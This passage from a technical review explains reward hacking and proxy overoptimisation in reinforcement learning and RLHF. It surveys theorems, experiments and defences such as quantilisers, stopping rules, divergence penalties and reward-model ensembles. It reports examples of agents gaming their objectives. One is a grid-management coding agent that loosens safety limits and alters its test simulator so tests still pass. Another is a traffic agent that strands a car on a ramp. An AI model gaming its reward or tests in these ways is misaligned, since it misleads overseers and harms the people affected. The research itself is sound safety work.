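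Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's rewards and Starling's rewards for the Llama text looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens were heavy-tailed, but random tokens are a less realistic starting policy than the Llama model.

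Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so the researchers also used a search method, originally developed for attacks on language models, to find text that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward while diverging from the chat model by 13.35 nats. In the power-law example, by contrast, a policy could gain reward with little divergence.

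The evidence therefore favours light tails, at least for these two models. It isn't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed total reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues' theorem for that case would rule out the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that independence probably fails in practice, though they allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

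A reward model can fail in this way even if it is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has normal errors with a variance of 4 for those with quality between −1 and 1. At a high enough threshold, nearly every answer that passes is a middling one with a large positive error. They state that the average quality of these answers tends to 0, but the correct limit appears to be 1, because answers near the top of the middling range need a slightly smaller error to pass. With either limit, average quality stops improving as the threshold rises. If the proxy instead had normal errors of the same size that were independent of quality, average quality would rise indefinitely.

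### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several features of the world but can put only some of them in the proxy. Because the features compete for limited resources, an agent that maximises the proxy will take resources from every omitted feature until each is at its minimum.

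Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose those two start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, so the true reward is 16. At first, shifting resources to revenue and engagement quality helps, and the true reward reaches its maximum of 20 when all four features are at 5. But the proxy is then 10 and can still rise. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, the other two end at about 7.1 each, and the true reward is 14.1, lower than at the start.

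Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which every proxy that omits a feature eventually makes the designer worse off, however the agent optimises it. One condition is, loosely, that changing the world in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further gain in a feature is worth less relative to the resources it uses. The other is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to outweigh the gains. In the recommender example, if diversity and well-being could never fall below 4, full optimisation would end with a true reward of about 19.7, above the starting 16. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises the proxy to its limit, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

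Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes. The first is an agent that leaves all omitted features as they are, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Such an agent is hard to build because the designer would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that it always rewards the features that matter most at the time. The recommender's designers would start with revenue and engagement quality and stop once all four features were level. They prove that this second fix improves the outcome if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designers update the proxy. If the agent might waste resources, the best available guarantee comes from switching it off at once.

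### How much a designer would have to specify

Adding features makes a proxy more detailed, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to put a lower limit on how much detail it would need. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent reached them. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and a very capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

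They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best that a policy could do with no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with a randomly set controller simply falls over, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other baseline is what happens when a highly capable agent maximises an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be far worse because the agent would rearrange the world to no good purpose. An outcome is catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a safety threshold s somewhere between the two. Their theorem says that a safe proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

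(1 / p) × D(s ‖ u)

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number u is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability u.

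The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable. One safe outcome is of little use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify many. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, it needs to identify about a million.

With s at 0.5, u at 0.001 and p at one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, a large but feasible number. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures for a coding agent that runs a company's software. They suppose that specifying one outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, could take terabytes, and that the list could need millions or billions of outcomes. But D reflects how much information it takes to find some safe outcome,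 not to describe one in full. If one arbitrary outcome in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to find one. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is extremely small.

The theorem also assumes that an agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's, but learned reward models are meant to generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend it to outcomes that fall into known groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. They argue that this hardly lowers the bound if either all or none of the outcomes in a group are achievable. That seems a strong assumption, because a group as broad as "the lights stay on" contains many outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them.

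Their example of the danger is easier to accept than the size of the bound. In it, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could rule out this strategy once they had thought of it, but they couldn't list every other harmful strategy in advance.

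In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. They use a KL penalty to keep the agent near the best uninformed policies. With this penalty, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure give a better result than the uninformed baseline. The theorem requires only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. Gans's three-answer example shows the same pattern. But the theorem doesn't specify how much pressure is right, and the gain it guarantees may be very small.

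Real agents only partly resemble the selection model. Developers train language models on rewards, but they limit how far the policy can move, often stop training early, and then deploy the model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the deployed model is not explicitly optimising an objective of this kind. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were, but Marklund and colleagues leave open when that would happen. In the selection model, the proxy also cannot be corrected after the agent starts work. The warning therefore applies most directly to a future system that plans extremely well towards a fixed objective.

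### Bounded rewards and quantilisers

Capping the reward is a simple defence against heavy-tailed error. If every output scores between 0 and 10, raising the probability of a hack by 0.001 adds at most 0.01 to the average reward, so the policy can no longer make the large gain with little KL divergence seen in the power-law example. The cap has to apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a function of the average reward would make matters worse, because once the average is high enough, the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence and keeping only its rare hacks.

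Capping rewards is a drawback when extreme results matter. A trading agent with capped rewards may have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without trouble. A cap also doesn't prevent the other failures in this section. In Gans's example, every score lay between 0.48 and 0.64, and unlimited optimisation still led to the hack.

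Quantilisers limit the optimisation instead of the reward. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed them in 2015. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

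expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

Sampling from the top 10% multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. Taylor also showed that quantilisers achieve the highest expected proxy reward among strategies that limit costs in this way.

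This protection differs from a KL penalty, which limits an average over everything the policy does and so can let a rare error become far more likely. In the power-law example, a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats from the trusted distribution made an extreme error 100,000 times as likely. A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% has a larger divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but can make that error at most 10 times as likely.

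The guarantee limits hidden costs but does not ensure any benefit. In the power-law row of the first table, keeping roughly the top 62% of options gives an average true reward of 0.80, while keeping the top 1% gives 0.55. Keeping a smaller fraction, q, would also weaken the limit on hidden costs.

Quantilisers also depend heavily on the trusted distribution. If it contains disastrous actions, multiplying their probability by 10 may be unacceptable, and if it contains no good ones, the agent cannot find any. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly when an agent makes many decisions in a row. Ten separate choices from the top 10% can make a sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. This is a serious problem when the harm comes only from the whole sequence, though it matters little when each choice does separate harm.

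## Why reinforcement learning can first serve the true goal and then harm it

Most of the results so far treat optimisation as a choice from a fixed set of options. A reinforcement learning agent changes its policy gradually, and its actions affect which situations it meets later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward can rise for the first part of training and then fall. The explanation requires only a proxy that differs from the true reward and an agent that can't do everything at once, so it applies even without heavy-tailed error or a change in the environment.

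### Policies as points in a shape

The explanation starts from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a)

The sum runs over all time steps, and γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose there is one state with two actions, and γ is 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 10, so a policy that takes the first action 70% of the time has occupancies of 7 and 3. If the actions earn rewards of 1 and 2, the return is 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13.

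In general, the return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's occupancy times its reward. The return is therefore linear in the occupancies, even when it depends on the policy's action probabilities in a complicated way. This means a reward function defines the direction in the space of occupancies in which the return rises fastest.

The occupancies that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Each corner is the occupancy of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. The sides are flat because an agent can't take an action a negative number of times and can't spend the same time in two states. In the one-state example, the polytope is the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). With 100 states and four actions, it has 300 dimensions.

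Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between their directions, after removing any part of a reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return. If the angle is zero, all policies rank in the same order under both rewards. At 90°, moving straight in the direction of one reward doesn't change the other.

### The turn at the boundary

A two-dimensional example shows how training goes wrong. Suppose an agent produces useful work x and surface polish y, neither of which can be negative. Because effort is limited, x + y/2 can be at most 1. Separately, y can be at most 1. The proxy reward is x + y, but the true reward is x alone, so the angle between the two reward vectors is 45°.

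Training starts near the origin, where the agent does little work and adds little polish. The proxy rises fastest when work and polish increase equally, so the policy increases both at the same rate until it reaches the effort limit at (2/3, 2/3). After that, the policy can only raise the proxy by moving along the limit, giving up half a unit of work for each extra unit of polish. Training ends at (1/2, 1), where polish is at its maximum.

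| Stage of training | Useful work (true reward) | Polish | Proxy reward | Proxy gain per unit of distance since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Effort runs out | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| End | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.45 |

The proxy gave polish too much credit from the beginning, but this did no harm while the agent could increase work and polish together.

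Training on a larger problem meets many boundaries and changes direction at each one. After a turn, the true reward can fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, the proxy is about 18° from the perpendicular and 45° from the true reward, which is enough for the true reward to fall. If the true reward had been x + 0.6y, only 14° from the proxy, it would have kept rising along the effort limit.

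Karwowski and colleagues also prove that under steepest ascent, where training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. As training continues, the path points less and less in the proxy's own direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

### A rule for when to stop

This slowdown gives a designer something to watch. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

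proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction vector

In the example, the vector is (1, 1), with a length of about 1.41, and sin(45°) is about 0.71, so the threshold is 1. The diagonal stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance, so training continues. The next stretch would gain only 0.45, so training stops at (2/3, 2/3), just before the true reward starts to fall. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake, since that contradicts the theorem behind the rule.)

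The rule works because the gain per unit of distance shows how far the path has turned away from the proxy. Along the effort limit, the path is about 72° from the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be another 45° away on the far side of the proxy, or 117° from the path, and the true reward falls whenever this angle exceeds 90°. The rule stops training as soon as some true reward within θ of the proxy would fall. If gains slow steadily along the path, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on it.

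That guarantee is pessimistic. If the true reward were x + 2y, which is also within 45° of the proxy, continuing to (1/2, 1) would raise it from 2 to 2.5. The designer can't tell from the proxy which case applies. The rule also fails to reach the best policy for the original true reward, which does only useful work and scores 1. But a designer who knows only the 45° limit has no safer choice than (2/3, 2/3), because the true reward might be work alone or polish alone.

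Improving the policy further requires more information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues outline an algorithm that turns to a better judge, which takes more resources to consult, whenever the rule would stop training, and then continues with a corrected proxy. They prove that the algorithm reaches the best policy if repeated consultation eventually removes all the error in the proxy.

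### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this pattern is in small artificial environments they generated: grids, grids with a cliff, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each one they drew two random rewards, used the first as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained policies under increasing optimisation pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

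That percentage depends on the mixture of environments and proxies, so it doesn't estimate the risk in real systems. Comparisons between cases are more informative. In another set of random environments, the drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, although the correlation was only 0.29. The true reward also tended to peak later with closer proxies. The number of states made no clear difference.

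Early stopping prevented every drop, excluding 320 cases where the software failed to produce a result. But it also gave up some true reward, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random networks to 44% on the cliff grids. The losses were very uneven, and half the runs in the random networks lost about 0.1% or less.

The true reward did not drop, but this mostly confirms the theorem, because the researchers set the threshold using the actual angle between the proxy and the true reward. A designer would have to estimate that angle, perhaps by asking experts to score a sample of behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the rule may do no better than ordinary training.

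A reader of the forum version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy's error is always small, maximising it gives a nearly optimal result. On this view, real failures happen because the proxy stops resembling the goal at all in some new situation, as in the cobra story.

A small angle still allows this. Suppose an environment has 10,000 pairs of states and actions, each with a proxy reward of 1 or −1, and the true reward is identical except for one pair where it is 10 lower. The angle is only about 6°, yet an agent that spent all its time on that pair would do terribly on the true reward. As the objection suggests, the hard part of using the rule is that the designer's limit on the angle has to cover behaviour nobody has examined. An estimate from ordinary behaviour could easily be too low.

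Another reader doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through a polytope. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow such a path, but they tested only environments small enough to solve almost exactly.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer might prefer a proxy that needs no stopping rule because optimising it can never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

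proxy return of π > proxy return of π′, but true return of π < true return of π′

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable: moving to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is also unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 rather than 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the other two rooms together.

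These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, a policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise cleans nothing has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5 each. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, raising the proxy return can lower the true return if the agent can use any policy, including random ones. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Limiting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't remove this risk.

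The result follows from the same linear geometry. Unless the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction, an agent inside the polytope can always make a small move that raises one and lowers the other. In the work-and-polish example, moving from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.35, 0.5) raises the proxy from 0.80 to 0.85 and lowers the true reward from 0.40 to 0.35. Steepest ascent would never make that move, because the diagonal raises the proxy faster. The definition still counts it because it covers every pair of policies, however similar they are and however unlikely training is to go from one to the other.

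The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues note that training on dishes would be very unlikely to find that policy. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Any proxy at a non-zero angle to the true reward is hackable, but about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues had no drop in the true reward.

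Useful unhackable proxies usually do exist for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues originally claimed that they exist for any finite set in which at least two policies differ in occupancy, meaning how often they visit states and take actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the occupancies not all lie on one line. The original claim fails for a set of two policies, whose occupancies always lie on one line. If the true reward ranks policy A above policy B, a proxy that keeps this order is no different from the true reward, one that reverses it is hackable, and one that scores them equally is uninformative.

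Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should train a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then check the policy before deploying it. This is sensible advice even for someone who finds the definition too strict, since the theorem rules out any general assurance from the reward function alone.

### Sudden drops in more capable agents

Before this theory appeared, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had measured how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed proxies across four simulations: traffic control, the response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, and also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations.

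The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Four of those falls were phase transitions, meaning that beyond some level of capability the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply. In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a highway with little disruption, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the more numerous highway cars never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped car stuck on the ramp.

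The polytope offers a plausible explanation for the phase transitions, because the best policy for a proxy can jump from one corner to a distant one. But Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, whereas the geometric account describes a single agent during training, so their results don't test it directly. The results do show that a designer can't rely on the proxy for a warning, because the proxy rose rapidly at a phase transition, making the larger network look like a clear improvement.

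Greater capability didn't always harm the true goal. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and generally scored more points.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether automatic detectors could identify the harmful policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. Each detector they reported performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

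### Judging a proxy against ordinary behaviour

In most of Pan and colleagues' simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where hacking occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

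As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes, this definition is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. A drop in true reward during training is also not enough to meet it. In the work-and-polish example, the true reward ends at 0.5, well above its starting value near zero, so the final policy does not count as hacking if the base policy is the untrained agent. If the base policy is a worker who already achieves 0.6, the same final policy does count as hacking. The choice of base policy therefore matters, but the definition matches the practical question of whether the designer would have been better off without the optimisation.

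The definition leads to a guarantee. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of a state-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, minus 1, with the average taken over the pairs that the new policy visits. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower limit is about −0.38, so the true reward may have fallen.

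Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty based on this chi-squared divergence. The usual KL penalty can miss a rare but extreme change. In the earlier power-law example, the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

The new penalty also compares occupancies instead of action probabilities. Small changes in action can add up over time. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a limit on the harm. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for an agent that holds a long conversation or uses tools.

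Occupancies are hard to calculate in a large environment, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and use its output to estimate the divergence. They tested the method on RLHF, on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations with some changes to the rewards, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but gains proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler. For RLHF, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

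| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

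Without a penalty, the result was worse than the base policy every time. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference for glucose, where the penalty on actions brought no improvement. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty outperformed the KL penalty by less than the variation between KL runs. The researchers didn't train directly on the larger reward model because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

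These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer normally couldn't observe. The theory gives a way to set the strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some measurements of the true reward. Staying close to the base policy also limits how much the policy can improve. In the pandemic simulation, the penalised policy was only slightly better than the base policy, while training on the true reward did far better than either.

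## Overoptimisation measured in language models trained on human preferences

Finding the point where a language model's true reward starts to fall requires measuring it many times during training, and paying people for that many judgements is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose preferences they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

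They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, takes n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

When n is 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. When n is 60,000, it is about 10 nats, so each extra nat takes nearly three times as many answers.

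One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy rated "A sponge" the best of ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. It rated a sentence about a tornado the best of 100, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

### Two curves and their peaks

Single prompts gave erratic results, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that

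best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards, and their values differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

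For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain disappears at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at about 20 nats and the gain disappears at about 148.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite.

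Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. At equal proxy scores the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues also interpret the curves using the variants of Goodhart's law, attributing the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional error and the β term mostly to extremal error.

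### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. The peak's position depends exponentially on 1/β, so even a modest fall in β moves it a long way. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from about 20 nats to about 106.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

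A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a better position. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, saw sudden drops in larger networks, though a comparison of two sizes can't rule out such drops.

At any given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

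Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term, βd ln k, is the benefit of fresh feedback. In the example, four rounds instead of one would add about 2.5 to a peak gain of 1.8. This figure is predicted from the formula rather than measured, and the formula cannot hold for large k because it implies that the benefit grows without limit. Even in the formula, new rounds do not reduce the regressional loss in α.

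### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, they prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

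Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. In the model, true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, and the best of m draws beats the average by roughly σ√(2 ln m). A budget of K nats is enough to pick the best of about eᴷ answers, which gives the first limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data carry no information about any others, which gives the second limit.

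The smaller of the two limits decides the result, so Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near ln(pM), which is about 9.2 nats when pM is 10,000 and 11.5 when it is 100,000. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks letting the policy exploit the proxy's errors. The bound only levels off, so the evidence for an actual fall still comes from experiments. p is also hard to measure, which makes the advice more useful for adjusting K as a dataset grows than for choosing it initially.

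The formula also implies that extra comparisons bring small returns. A tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons, raises √(ln M) by about 12%, from 3.03 to 3.39. If only one answer in 100 is relevant (p = 0.01), the same increase raises √(ln(pM)) by 22%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) was more clearly the better fit when the labels were exact.

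The slow growth therefore looks more certain than the exact formula. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so it doesn't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. The researchers picked the best n using gold scores, which a developer can't normally see. They tested the height of the peak, so the advice about where to set K is supported mainly by the theorem.

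### The same pattern without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the e^(r/λ) formula for the best RLHF policy gives the reward that a policy implies:

r = λ ln(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the raters' choices. The policy no longer has a fixed proxy to exploit, so one might hope that overoptimisation would disappear.

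*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimisation in models trained with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and were trained to summarise Reddit posts at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

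The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The results therefore support the rise and fall in win rates more strongly than they support either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody has compared. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no rater has seen C. If A and B start out equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives A and B 50% each as for one that gives them 5% each and C the other 90%. In the summarisation experiments, the training loss and the implied reward's accuracy at predicting preferences were both poor guides to quality, so a developer couldn't have used either to decide when to stop training.

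### Combining several reward models

If separate reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too highly should not get inflated scores from the rest. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

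For example, suppose five models score a hack at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score an honest answer at 1.5. The hack has the higher mean score, 2 against 1.5, but the lower minimum, 1 against 1.5. The variance of its scores is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves it with 0, while the honest answer stays at 1.5.

Coste and colleagues followed the setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, even with flipped labels, while plain averaging did overoptimise when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline in gold score but needed a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2,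 which noticeably lowered the final gold score. A KL penalty may therefore be more useful alongside a better reward than as the only safeguard.

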